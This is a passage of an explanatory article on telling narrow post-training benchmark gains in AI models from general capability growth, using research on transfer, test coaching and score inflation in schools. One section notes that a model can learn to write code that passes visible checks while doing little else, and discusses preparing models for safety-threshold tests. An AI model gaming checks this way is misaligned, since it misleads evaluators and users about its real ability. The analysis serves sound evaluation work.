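# Telling targeted post-training gains from broad capability growth in frontier AI models

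## What a rise in a test score can mean

Developers of large AI models and outside evaluators measure progress with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, it might contain several hundred programming problems and count each one as solved if the model's code passes a set of automatic checks. When a model's score rises after further training, the model may have become more capable in general, or it may have improved only on that benchmark and similar tasks. An evaluator can't tell which from the score alone, and needs other evidence to find out what else improved.

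Education researchers and psychologists have studied the same problem in people for over a century. In their terms, coaching is preparation aimed at raising the score on a particular test, whether or not it also raises the ability tested. Score inflation is the part of a score gain that does not reflect a gain in what the test is meant to measure. Most of this vocabulary fits machines well enough once the stages of a model's training are clear.

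In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and picks up grammar, facts and some skill at whatever tasks the text contains. Post-training then makes the model useful in general or skilled at chosen tasks. One common method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects example answers and trains the model to imitate them. Another is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Developers use RL heavily for mathematics and programming partly because it needs only a way to check results, not example answers.

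Both methods can teach a model something new. They can also get the model to use an ability it already had, which researchers call elicitation, for instance by making it write out its working before it answers.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally, because pretraining text and many benchmarks both come largely from the public web. A developer can also train on the test task, using material of the same kind as a benchmark's questions but not the questions themselves, and this raises scores too.

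### Near and far transfer

Transfer is the effect of learning one thing on performance at another. Near transfer is improvement on tasks that closely resemble the trained ones, and far transfer is improvement on tasks that share little with them. *Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) gives the example of an algebra student who gets better at geometry (near) or at Chinese (far).

Schools once relied on far transfer, teaching Latin and mathematics partly because educators believed that these subjects strengthened reasoning and memory in general. Thorndike and Woodworth tested this belief in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901). In one experiment, people practised marking every word containing both an e and an s on a printed page until they were much faster, and took tests on other marking tasks before and after this practice. In another, people estimated the areas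 of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. They improved a good deal at the rectangles, and less at other shapes of the same size. Accuracy could differ even between neighbouring sizes. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 square centimetres and 3.1 for areas of 42. With only ten guesses at each size, any one such difference could be luck, but the experimenters put the odds at 7 to 1 that at least some of the large ones were real.

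From such results the two psychologists concluded that practice on one task improves performance on another only where the tasks have elements in common. A person who has practised estimating the areas of rectangles may judge a triangle's area by comparing it with a remembered rectangle of 49 square centimetres, or may have noticed a tendency to guess low and correct for it everywhere. Both tasks use the remembered rectangle and the habit of correcting, and on this theory such shared elements account for all of the improvement on the new task.

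The common-elements theory gives no independent way to list the elements that tasks share. In 1908 Charles Judd had boys throw darts at an underwater target, which refraction made appear in the wrong place, and explained refraction to half of them. The explanation made no difference at first, but when Judd changed the depth of the water, the boys who knew the principle adjusted far better. This result can be read as evidence against the theory, because a general principle carried over, or as consistent with it, because the principle was itself a common element. Later psychologists tried to specify the elements by making them smaller, so that tasks with no surface likeness could still share some.

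AI researchers have an advantage here because they can read a model's written reasoning. *Breaking Barriers* (2025), a study of whether gains from RL carry over to unseen fields, had one model solve 1,470 tasks from its benchmarks and another label each step of the reasoning as restating the question, planning, executing, verifying and so on. But almost any two tasks will share labels as broad as "planning", so the old problem of deciding what counts as an element remains.

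In 2002 psychologists still disagreed about whether far transfer happens at all. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, attributed the disagreement to how researchers had compared studies. A task can be far from the training in one respect and near in another, but researchers had called all such cases "far". They proposed describing the distance along nine dimensions instead.

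Three of the dimensions describe the content that transfers. The learned skill may be a fixed procedure or a general principle. The performance change may be in speed, accuracy or choice of approach, depending on what the experimenter measures. The memory demand is low if someone tells the learner which skill to use, and high if the learner has to recall the skill and recognise that it applies. *Brief Strategy Training in Aging* summarises the prediction that transfer is most likely when a learner applies a deep general principle to a specific task, the two tasks have similar requirements, and the memory demand is low.

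The other six dimensions describe context: the field of knowledge, the physical setting, the time elapsed, the purpose, the social setting and the modality (such as speech or writing). *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, applies them to a student who learns some genetics in class and, over the winter break, talks with a relative about the chance that the relative's baby will have brown eyes. The knowledge is nearly the same and little time has passed, but the place, purpose and modality are different.

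The same exercise can be adapted to a model. Suppose a developer uses RL to train a model on Python puzzles that each fit in a single message and come with automatic checks. An evaluator then gives the model two new tasks, drafting a commercial lease for a client in a chat window and fixing a bug in a company's Python codebase of thousands of files.

| Dimension | From puzzles to drafting a lease | From puzzles to repairing company code |
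|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | Only general habits can help, such as covering every case | Specific programming techniques can help too |
| Performance change | Automatic checks before, a lawyer's judgement now | Automatic checks both times |
| Memory demand | High: nothing in the request points back to the puzzles | Lower: the code itself is a reminder |
| Field of knowledge | Far | Near |
| Physical setting (for a model, the software around it) | Near: text in, text out | Far: many files, a command line, tools |
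| Time elapsed (for a model, other training in between) | Near, if the test follows directly | Near, if the test follows directly |
| Purpose | Far: two parties will rely on the lease | Far: customers will use the product |
| Social setting | Far: the client answers and changes the instructions | Near: the model works alone |
| Modality | Far: legal prose | Near: code |

Drafting the lease is farther from the puzzles on most rows, but not all. If the model fails at the repair job, it may have learned the programming techniques but been unable to navigate the files. An evaluator who had classified code repair only as "near transfer" would probably conclude that the model had learned nothing from the puzzles.

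A single row can also include problems at different distances from the training data. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) fine-tuned models on worked solutions to mathematics problems and found that gains on other problems depended more on sharing the training set's method of solution than on sharing its topic. For a model, two problems on the same topic can therefore be farther apart than two on different topics that are solved the same way.

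Barnett and Ceci concluded that no single figure for the size of far transfer makes sense. Gobet and Sala grant that some cases are ambiguous, but think that near and far are easy to tell apart in most, and that whether different kinds of training have different effects should be tested rather than assumed. Both positions have some merit. *Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning* points out that "context" often means the room in memory research and the similarity of the materials in educational training. But a single scale can be informative if researchers design its steps deliberately. In *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026), gains after both SFT and RL shrank along a planned series of tasks from near to far. *Multi-Dimensional Assessment for AI Cognition (MAAC)* (2026) proposes grading AI systems with Barnett and Ceci's taxonomy, though it is so far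 a framework without measurements.

### Where a prepared test-taker's gain comes from

Distance describes how far a gain reaches, but not what the gain consists of. Research on test preparation helps more with that second question. *The Impact of Test Preparation on Performance of Large-Scale Educational Tests* (Hao, Baird and colleagues, 2025) pooled 28 studies and found an average gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation. It uses the psychologist Samuel Messick's 1982 definition of test preparation as "any intervention procedure specifically undertaken to improve test scores". Messick added that preparation might work by improving the skills that the test measures, the skills of taking the test, or both.

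This definition depends on intention. Reading novels counts as preparing for a vocabulary test only if the pupil does it to raise the score. The definition is hard to apply to AI models because outsiders seldom know what a developer was aiming at. A safer term is "target test", meaning the test whose score the developer meant, or may have meant, to raise.

Hao and colleagues also cite a list by Arendasy and colleagues (2016) of four possible reasons a test-taker's score rises after preparation. The list comes mainly from research on people who take the same cognitive test twice, so it may not cover everything that happens in a preparation course, let alone in training a model. But each of the four has a recognisable counterpart in a language model.

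The simplest explanation for a higher score is familiarity with the test. People lose marks on an unfamiliar test while they work out its format. A model may likewise lose marks because it puts its final answer where the grading program does not check, or because it does not know the commands of the software in which the test runs. A few hundred training examples can fix this. The model has gained no ability, but the later score may well be more accurate because the earlier one was too low. Training can also raise a score through elicitation, which brings out an ability the model already had but was not using. An evaluator can check for both by giving the model from before the training clear instructions and a few worked examples. If this closes most of the gap between the two scores, the ability was already there.

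Test-taking skill includes guessing well and eliminating wrong answers. A model can learn that the longest option in a multiple-choice question is often correct, or that a wrong guess loses no points. In programming, it can learn to write code that passes the visible checks but does little else. A score raised in these ways is misleading, and it should drop when the evaluator removes the answer options or adds checks the model has not seen.

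A model can also gain knowledge or ability specific to the test. If a benchmark consists of faults in twelve Python projects, a model may learn how the files in those projects fit together and which functions tend to break. This is a real skill, and it is useful to people who work on those projects. The model will do well on new faults in the same projects, but no better than before on faults in other projects.

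People usually hope a higher score means that a model's general ability has improved. A model that has become better at keeping track of a long chain of conditions should improve on code, contracts and timetables, including on tests its developer has never looked at. Establishing such a general improvement requires several tests that share little with the training or with one another.

Contamination is not on the list, presumably because examiners try to keep their questions secret. A model that has memorised the answers is like a pupil with a stolen copy of the exam. Its gain can disappear once someone rewrites the questions, even if the new ones are of the same kind and difficulty.

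### The share of a gain that carries over

In practice the usual way to separate these sources is a second test. An audit test is a test of the same ability for which nobody prepared. Take an invented case. Before post-training, a model scores 40 out of 100 on the target test and 40 out of 100 on the audit test. Afterwards it scores 70 on the target test and 46 on the audit test. The retained share of the gain is the rise on the audit test divided by the rise on the target test:

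(46 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 6 / 30 = 0.2

A fifth of the gain on the first test carries over to the second. If both tests measure the same ability, such as repairing faults in Python code, it is about right to call the other four fifths inflation. If the second test were one of legal drafting, the same result would show only that the gain was narrow, and nobody had promised a broad one. So the share that carries over means little unless we know how much the two tests differ and in what ways.

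Even with a well-chosen audit test, the figure of 0.2 can be badly wrong. One reason is that the tests can differ in difficulty even when the model starts with the same score on both. Suppose the model could already answer 40 questions on each test. Another 30 questions on the target test were slightly too hard for it, compared with only 6 on the audit test, where the remaining 54 were far too hard. A modest, general improvement that let the model answer all the slightly harder questions would raise its scores to 70 and 46. These are the same scores that gave the figure of 0.2, but here there is no inflation. To check for this, the evaluator can run both tests on other models that nobody prepared for either test. If those models also tend to score 46 on the audit test when they score 70 on the target test, the gap comes from the questions.

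A ceiling on the audit test similarly distorts the share, so the evaluator understates how much of the gain carried over. Suppose that 52 of the test's questions have faulty answer keys, so that no model can score above 48 by answering correctly. The model has then gained 6 of the 8 available points. A ceiling on the target test leads the evaluator to overstate how much carried over. If that test tops out at 70 but the model would have reached 90 on a longer version, the true share is 6 out of 50, or 12 per cent.

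A score also depends on which questions happen to be on the test, and this causes sampling error. With 100 questions, and treating the scores before and after training as independent, the 6-point rise on the audit test has a standard error of about 7 points. The true change could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 20, and the retained share anywhere from zero to roughly two thirds. With 2,500 questions, the range for the retained share narrows to between a tenth and three tenths. Comparing the model's answers question by question before and after training also helps, because both scores come from the same questions and much of the sampling error cancels out.

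Small samples are most misleading when someone searches them for patterns. Gobet and Sala retell a demonstration in which a computer randomly generated the results of 30 simulated studies of the link between job satisfaction and commitment to an employer, using a true correlation of 0.33 and samples of about 40 people. The correlations shown to readers ranged from −0.10 to 0.56, and the link seemed stronger in large organisations than in small ones. An evaluator with a dozen small audit tests could just as easily mistake chance variation for evidence that a training method carries over to chemistry but not to law.

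A comparison before and after training also needs a control group. *Up, down, and all around?* explains that in studies of people, some of the improvement may come from having taken the assessments before, and some from motivation or general arousal. A model with fixed weights does not improve by taking a test, but between runs evaluators often change the instructions, the tools, or the amount of computing the model may use for each answer. Any of these changes can raise both scores and make a narrow gain look general. The closest equivalent of a control group is a copy of the model that has had the same amount of training on unrelated material and is tested in the same way.

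### Forecasts, safety thresholds and purchasing

Suppose the invented model's gains took a year. Extending the target test's trend in a straight line gives a perfect score in one more year, while the same method gives nine years for the audit test, at 6 points a year. Straight-line forecasts are crude, but more careful methods have the same problem if they use benchmark scores as input.

Mistaking a narrow gain for a general one, or the reverse, can lead to too much caution or too little. Several AI developers have promised to add safeguards once a model reaches a set level of some dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, and they use tests to determine when it has. A narrow gain on such a test can trigger expensive precautions for a model that is no more dangerous than the last one. A general gain is more worrying, because abilities that nobody tested will have improved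 too. Developers also have a reason to prepare a model deliberately for a safety test, since a low score may only mean that the model was unfamiliar with the format, and someone who wanted to misuse it could supply the missing preparation fairly easily.

A buyer is in a simpler position, because the buyer's own work serves as the audit test. If a firm chooses the invented model because it scored 70 on the target test, and the firm's tasks resemble the audit test, it will get 46 usable results out of every hundred, compared with 40 from the older model. The firm will still have to check all hundred, because it can't tell beforehand which 54 are wrong.

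## A school district retakes its old test

In 1990, 840 third-graders at 36 schools in a large, poor American city took a test that their district had used until spring 1986. Both that test and its replacement were ordinary multiple-choice tests bought from commercial publishers. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) used the old test as an audit test, to check whether the district's published scores overstated what pupils had learned. People in the district regarded its testing as high-stakes, meaning that the results had consequences for pupils, teachers or schools.

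The study reports scores in grade equivalents, which divide the school year into ten months. A score of 3.7 is typical of American pupils in the seventh month of third grade. The district tested in spring, so 3.7 was the national average for third-graders at that point in the year. A publisher sets this scale by giving the test to a national sample of pupils, whose results become the test's norms. The new test's norms were seven years more recent than the old test's and harder to meet. The old test's publisher had since issued newer norms too, so the researchers could score the 1990 results against both the original norms and the newer ones.

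| Median school | Old test, 1986 | New test, 1987 | New test, 1990 | Old test, 1990, old norms | Old test, 1990, newer norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.83 | 3.7 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 | just above 3.1 |
| Vocabulary | 3.8 | – | 3.6 | 3.4 | about 3.4 |

Mathematics scores fell by about half a school year when the district changed tests, then recovered by 1990. But on the old test, with the same questions and norms, the median school scored four months lower in 1990 than in 1986. The newer norms allow a fairer comparison with the new test, and under them the gap between the two tests in 1990 was six months.

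The median school scored 3.7 on the new test before teachers were used to it, and 3.7 on the old test four years after the district dropped it. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the whole recovery from 3.7 to 4.3 was specific to the new test. This is only a rough inference, because the two tests' scales differ and nobody gave the old test in 1987. We therefore can't calculate a retained share of the gain from the study, only the gap between the two tests in one year.

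Some schools had much larger gaps, with five of the 36 scoring at least a year lower on the old test and one scoring three years and three months lower. Only five schools did better on the old test, by about three months at most. The larger gaps are partly due to the new test's scale, which spreads high scores far apart. The researchers also compared the scores of roughly 750 pupils who had taken both tests. In mathematics, the median pupil was at the 67th percentile nationally on the new test and the 51st on the old one.

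A change in the student population can't explain the overall decline. Scores on the old test tended to fall further at schools where minority enrolment had grown, but the typical school's enrolment had changed by less than two percentage points.

### What the controls rule out

Pupils might do worse on an audit test because they do not care about it or because they had memorised questions from the district's test. To check for both, the researchers gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of the new test, a second set of questions built to the same plan, a few weeks after the district's own testing. Low motivation or memorised questions would have lowered the scores, but every median was within one month or two percentile points of the district's result. In mathematics, the median was 4.8 on the parallel form and 4.9 on the district's test.

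Pupils had just practised on the real test, which could have raised their second score and hidden a small loss, but only a very large practice effect could have hidden a loss of six months. The parallel form gave the same high scores as the district's test, while the old test gave much lower ones. Fresh questions written to the same plan, like the rewritten benchmarks AI researchers use, can therefore expose memorised answers but not teaching that fits the plan itself.

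For another comparison, the researchers wrote an alternate test that covered the new test's content in different formats, with open-ended questions and multiple-choice questions that had more than one right answer. Most pupils find these formats harder, however they were taught, so the researchers used pupils in two other districts to work out which scores on the two tests were equivalent, a procedure called equating. One of those districts had low-stakes testing, and the other had high-stakes testing but used a different test. Even after equating, 707 pupils in the original district scored 15 percentile points and seven months lower in mathematics on the alternate test than on the district's test.

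None of these pupils had retaken the old test, so the two results come from separate samples. The old test was also multiple-choice, but a different publisher had selected its content. The alternate test covered the same content as the new test in a different format. Both comparisons with the new test showed a mathematics gap of about seven months among individual pupils, which suggests that the district's teaching had adapted to the new test's content and question format.

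The reading results were less consistent. 620 pupils scored seven percentile points and three months lower on the alternate test than on the district's. The median school did very slightly better on the old test than on the new one, but the mean across schools was about three months lower on the old test. One reason for the small gap is that reading scores on the new test had never recovered after 1987, so there was little recent gain to inflate. The vocabulary gap was in between, at two months.

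The researchers had expected weaker inflation in reading, because national data already suggested it. They had also expected more inflation among lower-scoring minority pupils, but a preliminary analysis did not support this. A school's share of minority pupils had almost no relation to how far its scores on the old test had dropped.

### How fair questions lead to inflated scores

Daniel Koretz, the study's first author, later explained the mechanism in *Measuring Up* (2008) by imagining an employer who tests job applicants on 40 words. A typical high school student knows about 11,000 root words, according to a retelling in Education Week (2008), so the test samples about one in 275. It works well enough as long as nobody prepares, because people who know more of the 40 words usually know more of the others too. But if someone teaches every applicant the 40 words just before the test, nearly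 everyone scores high, and the remaining differences mostly reflect who paid attention. The applicants really do know the 40 words, but their scores no longer indicate how many other words they know.

Teachers rarely have the exact questions, but they can see what kinds of question come up every year. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) describes the result with two kinds of weight. A topic's test weight is how much the score rises for a small improvement on that topic (mathematically, a partial derivative). Its inference weight is how much the topic matters to the conclusion people want to draw, such as that a pupil is good at third-grade mathematics.

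Imagine a curriculum with ten equally important topics and a test that always covers the same four, with a quarter of the marks for each. Pupils know half of every topic, so they score 50, which is also a fair estimate of how much of the curriculum they know. Their teacher then moves time from the six untested topics to the four tested ones. Pupils now know 80 per cent of each tested topic and 40 per cent of each of the others. Their score is 80, but their knowledge of the curriculum is

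(4 × 80 + 6 × 40) / 10 = 56

The score has risen by 30 points and knowledge by 6. Each of the six untested topics has an inference weight of one tenth and a test weight of zero, so the teacher can neglect it without lowering the score. The same shift would have been good teaching if those topics had been unimportant.

Koretz calls this shift reallocation. He uses "coaching" more narrowly than usual, to mean drill in small details of the test. One preparation book for a Massachusetts test told pupils to memorise the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, because questions on the Pythagorean theorem generally have whole-number answers. A pupil can then get the marks without being able to use the theorem. Coached pupils may therefore not know even the tested topics, whereas after reallocation pupils know those topics as well as their scores indicate.

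Koretz (2005) argues in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* that aligning a test closely with the curriculum is not enough to prevent score inflation. People often propose alignment so that teaching to the test means teaching the right things. In the ten-topic example, every question is on the curriculum, and the score still overstates the gain by 24 points.

### Audit questions inside the live test

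Most American studies of score inflation have used the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) as the audit test. NAEP samples pupils in each state and has low stakes for schools, but it covers only a few grades and does not run every year. Koretz and Béguin add that separate audit tests usually have a different scale from the live test and may exclude different pupils, and that pupils may put less effort into them.

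They proposed self-monitoring assessments, which place audit questions inside the live test. Some cover parts of the curriculum that the test usually leaves out. Others present familiar content in an unfamiliar way. For example, if the usual questions on the Pythagorean theorem have whole-number answers, an audit question could have an answer that is not a whole number and requires a calculator. Pupils answer both kinds of question in one sitting, so differences in motivation should matter much less.

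*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reports trials of this method on New York State's mathematics tests, where other evidence had already shown severe inflation. In the first three years of the programme, eighth-grade scores had risen nearly seven times as much as the state's NAEP scores did over the four years spanning that period. Audit questions may be harder, so the researchers did not treat the raw difference in scores between them and the other questions as inflation. They checked whether the difference was larger for pupils whose teachers had most reason to drill them, especially those who had scored just below "proficient" the year before. Many of the trials showed the expected pattern, but a number showed no effect. In one of the three studies, each pupil saw only four audit questions, so some null results were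 likely even if the method works.

### Phelps's objections

Richard Phelps, who has worked in test development, rejects both the 1991 study and the explanation built on it. In *The Source of Lake Wobegon* (2010), he objects that the study never went beyond a preliminary conference paper, was not peer reviewed, and cannot be replicated because the district and the tests are still secret. His objection stands, although the researchers had reasons for the secrecy. They had promised confidentiality, and another district had withdrawn weeks before testing because it feared being identified.

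Phelps also suspects that the two tests covered different mathematics, but outsiders can't compare their content without the tests' names. One might include fractions and the other geometry, and the district could have changed its curriculum between 1986 and 1990 for its own reasons. The alternate test partly addresses this concern, since the researchers designed it to match the new test's content and still found a large gap.

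Phelps also doubts that the stakes were high. *Dan Koretz's Big Con* (2017) quotes a later book in which Koretz writes that scores mostly had no concrete consequences for pupils or teachers, and that there were no cash rewards. By current definitions, then, Phelps is right that the test was not high-stakes. This weakens any claim that high stakes caused the gap, particularly as the study had no comparison district without pressure to raise scores. The gap itself remains even if the stakes were low. Reallocation requires only that teachers want scores to rise, and the district published every school's median.

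In 1987 the physician John Cannell found that every state reported above-average results on commercial tests. Schools often kept the tests themselves and reused them for years, and some let teachers read them in advance. Almost none of these tests had formal stakes, so Phelps concludes that lax security inflated the scores.

His statistical evidence for this is weak. Using Cannell's data, Phelps measured inflation as the percentage points by which a state exceeded the national median, adjusted for its NAEP results. It averaged 10.6 points in 12 states with lax security and 8.9 in six with tight security. But in a regression on 20 states that also included stakes, general achievement and whether the state changed its questions, tighter security went with slightly more inflation, though the difference was well within chance. High stakes went with less inflation. Phelps grants that the data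 do not test the security explanation well, because some states may have described the security of a different test.

In the 1991 study, the results on the parallel form are evidence against leaked questions as the main cause, unless teachers had seen that form too. Phelps argues that motivation usually has a large effect on scores, so if pupils did equally well when the test did not count, the original test can't have had real stakes. But the pressure was on schools, and third-graders may try equally hard on any test their teacher gives them.

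Later research answers the complaint about secrecy better than the one about security. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues cite a state whose fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation with no gain on NAEP. This comparison does not depend on an anonymous district, but as Phelps points out, outsiders administer NAEP under tight security, so a gap between NAEP and a state test could still come from cheating. Comparisons within one test are more useful here. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues also describe a study by Shen in which schools improved more on the more "teachable" questions than on the others. Extra time or a leaked paper should have helped with both kinds, so lax security does not readily explain this pattern, though it can inflate scores.

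Phelps also argues that modern state tests don't sample at all, because their developers write at least one question for every standard in the curriculum. Koretz and Béguin had already addressed this point. A standard such as adding two-digit numbers covers sums with and without carrying, set out in columns or as word problems. One question tests only one version, and if that version is the same every year, teachers can concentrate on it.

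### State tests against the national assessment

In *Two Watches*, Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) compared two-year changes in state test scores across the country with the changes on NAEP, using reading and mathematics results for grades 4 and 8 from 2009 to 2024. They left out the three-year interval that spanned the pandemic and any interval in which a state's scores were not comparable from start to finish. That left 628 pairs of changes.

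NAEP typically tests about 1,750 pupils per state, grade and subject, so its averages change partly because of which pupils are sampled. State tests cover nearly every pupil. The model treats each observed change as a true change plus an error whose likely size is known. It estimates three things about the true changes: how much they vary between states, how closely the two tests' changes correlate, and how far apart those changes are on average.

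Gains on state tests exceeded gains on NAEP by an average of 0.045 standard deviations per two years over the full period. Since 2015, the gap averaged 0.049, as state scores rose by 0.041 and NAEP scores fell by 0.008. This gap is about half the size that earlier studies found in selected states. The researchers do not attribute all of it to score inflation, since pupils may have made real progress on material that their state's test covers and NAEP does not.

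The correlation between the true changes depends on the errors assumed in the state tests. If the only errors come from sampling pupils and from estimating averages from published proficiency categories, the correlation is 0.47 for the full period and 0.61 since 2015. But states also link each year's test to the previous one through a limited set of shared questions, which adds an error they do not report. An earlier study of one such test implies that this adds an error variance of roughly 0.002 to 0.004 over two years. Including it raises the correlation since 2015 from 0.61 to 0.70 at the low end of that range and 0.87 at the high end.

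The reason is in the formula for a correlation, which divides the covariance of the two changes by the square root of the product of their variances. With no extra error, this gives

0.00168 / √(0.00101 × 0.00746) = 0.61

If 0.004 of the variation in state results is error, the true variance of the state changes is only 0.00369. The covariance stays the same, and the result is

0.00168 / √(0.00100 × 0.00369) = 0.87

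So the two kinds of test may agree moderately or fairly closely about which states are improving. The estimated bias hardly changes under any of these assumptions.

A biased test can still be informative because it can track differences between states despite its bias. Since 2015, state test results have correlated with the true NAEP change about as well as NAEP's own noisy results have (0.61 for state tests and 0.57 for NAEP). Over the full period, NAEP's results had the higher correlation, at 0.63 compared with 0.47 for state tests.

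To estimate the NAEP change from a state result, the researchers subtract the average state-test gain, keep the share of the difference that usually shows up on NAEP too (about 22 per cent in the data since 2015), and add the average NAEP change. For example, a reported gain of 0.10 is 0.059 above the state-test average of 0.041, and 22 per cent of 0.059 is 0.013. Adding the average NAEP change of −0.008 gives an estimated true gain of 0.005, a twentieth of what the state reported.

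| Estimate of the true NAEP change, since 2015 | Typical error (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| State result as reported | 0.087 |
| State result minus the average bias | 0.072 |
| NAEP result as reported | 0.046 |
| State result, discounted as above | 0.025 |
| Both results combined | 0.022 |

Much of the discounted state result's large apparent advantage over NAEP comes from pulling every estimate towards the average. Guessing the average NAEP change for every state would already give a typical error of 0.032, the square root of the variance of 0.00101. Using the state results reduces this to 0.025, which is a useful improvement but smaller than the comparison with NAEP suggests.

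The method also requires the relation between the two tests to stay fairly stable. Reardon and colleagues checked this by predicting NAEP changes in periods they had left out when fitting the model. The typical error was 0.041 for 2022 to 2024 and 0.064 for 2017 to 2019, though some of that is noise in the NAEP results. They could calculate the discount only because many states had given both tests for years. One pair of results from one state would not have been enough to tell whether to keep 22 per cent of the difference or all of it.

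## Experiments on test preparation and cognitive training

In the school comparisons, researchers could only observe the results of what teachers had already done. An experiment measures the effect of preparation more directly, because the researcher decides who gets it and compares that group with people who don't.

Hao and colleagues pooled 28 experiments, mostly on college entrance exams and tests of English as a foreign language. About half assigned students at random. The others compared existing groups, and were included only if the researchers could show that the groups were similar at the start or could adjust for the difference. Preparation raised scores by an average of 0.26 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42), enough to move an average student past about 60 per cent of unprepared students.

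That interval is for the average effect, and individual courses varied far more than chance would explain. The estimated standard deviation of their true effects is 0.37. If the true effects are normally distributed, about two thirds lie between −0.11 and 0.63, and roughly one course in four has no benefit.

Courses on the subject matter of the test raised scores by 0.33, and drills in its exact content and format raised them by 0.32. Broad courses in general knowledge or skills made no measurable difference (−0.04). Courses that taught test-taking skills had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.05 for courses that did not. Courses that used commercial workbooks also had larger gains than those that did not (0.40 compared with 0.15). Timed practice tests and extra hours of teaching made no detectable difference.

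These comparisons are weaker evidence than the overall average, because nobody assigned features to the courses at random. A course with a workbook may differ from one without in many other ways. An earlier meta-analysis (1983) found broad training much more effective than drill, with an effect of 0.66, but only one of its 30 studies had tested broad training.

Briggs (2005), in *Meta-Analysis*, tested how well such patterns predict newer results. In 1990 Betsy Becker had pooled studies of coaching for the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and fitted equations that predicted a course's effect from its features. Briggs applied the equations to 24 newer results. The typical error was between 14 and 29 points, about as large as most of the effects, and including course features often made the predictions worse. One equation gave great weight to verbal instruction and practice questions.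 Nearly every course had both, and that weight depended mainly on a single study of a speed-reading course for university freshmen, which had neither.

Only four of the studies in Hao and colleagues' meta-analysis checked whether preparation for one test also raised scores on another. One gave a different English test to students who had prepared for the IELTS, and another asked students coached in SAT essay writing to write personal statements and letters of complaint. The average effect on the second test was 0.06, with a standard error of 0.08. Dividing 0.06 by 0.26 gives a retained share of slightly under a quarter, but with so few studies the true share could be zero or most of the gain. The data are consistent with Hao and colleagues' conclusion that preparation probably does not improve general ability, but are too limited to establish it.

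### Why coached students gain more than coaching adds

American coaching companies have advertised average SAT gains of over 100 points. At the time of the studies below, the exam had a mathematics section and a verbal section, each scored from 200 to 800 with a standard deviation of about 100 points. *Coaching for the SAT* (Powers, 1993) lists among common misconceptions the belief that the gain from one sitting to the next adequately measures the effect of coaching.

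*The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation* (Briggs, 2001) shows how much a raw score gain can overstate the effect of coaching. It analysed a national survey that included nearly 3,500 students who had taken both the SAT and the PSAT, a similar preliminary exam. Of these, 573 had attended a commercial course. Students overall gained about 60 points between the two exams. The coached students gained 30 points more than the others, or about 85 points compared with 55. Students who had simply stayed in school and taken a similar test again therefore gained most of the 85 points that an advertisement for coaching could truthfully quote.

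Coaching accounts for only part of the remaining 30 points, because students chose whether to enrol. Those who did were wealthier, more motivated and more likely to have private tutors. After adjusting for earlier scores, family background, school record, motivation and other preparation, Briggs estimated the effect of coaching at 21 points, about a quarter of the raw gain.

Domingue and Briggs (2009), in *Using Linear Regression and Propensity Score Matching to Estimate the Effect*, repeated the exercise with students in their last year of school in 2004. Coached students scored 54 points higher on the SAT than uncoached students, but they had already scored the equivalent of 39 points higher on the PSAT. Forty per cent of them also did more than ten hours of homework a week, compared with 25 per cent of uncoached students. Adjusting for these and other differences reduced the SAT gap to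 17 points.

Students may also sign up for a course because their first score was disappointing. Some of them just had a bad day and would have done better the next time without any help. Because of this effect, called regression to the mean, a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the benefit of the course.

The researchers also used matching, comparing each coached student with an uncoached one who, judging by background and record, had been about equally likely to enrol. This gave estimated effects of 24 points in mathematics and 14 in verbal. But the matched coached students still had better PSAT scores, and adjusting for that reduced the estimates to 15 and 9. Matching corrects only for differences that researchers have measured and managed to balance.

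Powers and Rock (1998), in *Effects of Coaching on SAT I*, surveyed more than 4,000 test-takers, about 500 of them coached, and also found that coaching raised scores far less than the companies claimed. Their estimates of the combined gain on the two sections ranged from 21 to 34 points. The College Board, which runs the SAT, sponsored the work and had an interest in a low figure. But Briggs, who had no ties to test makers or coaching companies, produced an estimate at the bottom of Powers and Rock's range.

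Random assignment removes self-selection. In the randomised studies that Briggs reviewed in 2005, the median effect was 12 points in mathematics and 14 in verbal, so the adjusted survey estimates seem about right. But the randomised courses averaged under 16 hours, less than half the length of the others, and longer or better courses might raise scores more. FairTest's *Redux*, from a group that campaigns against the misuse of standardised tests, reports one estimate of 63 points in mathematics alone.

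The surveys and randomised studies suggest that an SAT course typically adds about a tenth of a standard deviation per section. This is below Hao and colleagues' overall average but close to their figure of 0.14 for college admission tests. Between the two national surveys, the SAT dropped several kinds of question that people considered especially coachable, including analogies and antonyms. The estimated effect of coaching fell only from 21 points to 17, which is well within the margin of error.

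### The same questions or new ones

Part of a gain from practice can come from having seen the actual questions. In 1984, James Kulik and colleagues pooled 40 studies in which people took a practice test before the real one. Hao and colleagues report that scores in those studies rose by 0.42 standard deviations when the practice test was identical to the real one, and by 0.23 when it was an alternative form, like the parallel form in the 1991 school study.

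The difference of 0.19 is an estimate of how much people benefit from meeting the same questions again. They may remember an answer or how they worked it out, which doesn't help on any other test. The 0.23 must have other causes, since the questions were new. People may have learned the format, paced themselves better or become more skilled at that kind of question, but we can't tell from the figure how much each contributed. The 0.42 and the 0.23 also come from different sets of studies, so the people and tests may not have been comparable.

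Practice tests may have had so little effect in Hao and colleagues' data because students preparing for a real exam can almost never practise on its exact questions. The researchers add that educational exams test knowledge and understanding as well as reasoning, and that taking a practice paper teaches little knowledge or understanding.

### Training memory in the hope of improving everything else

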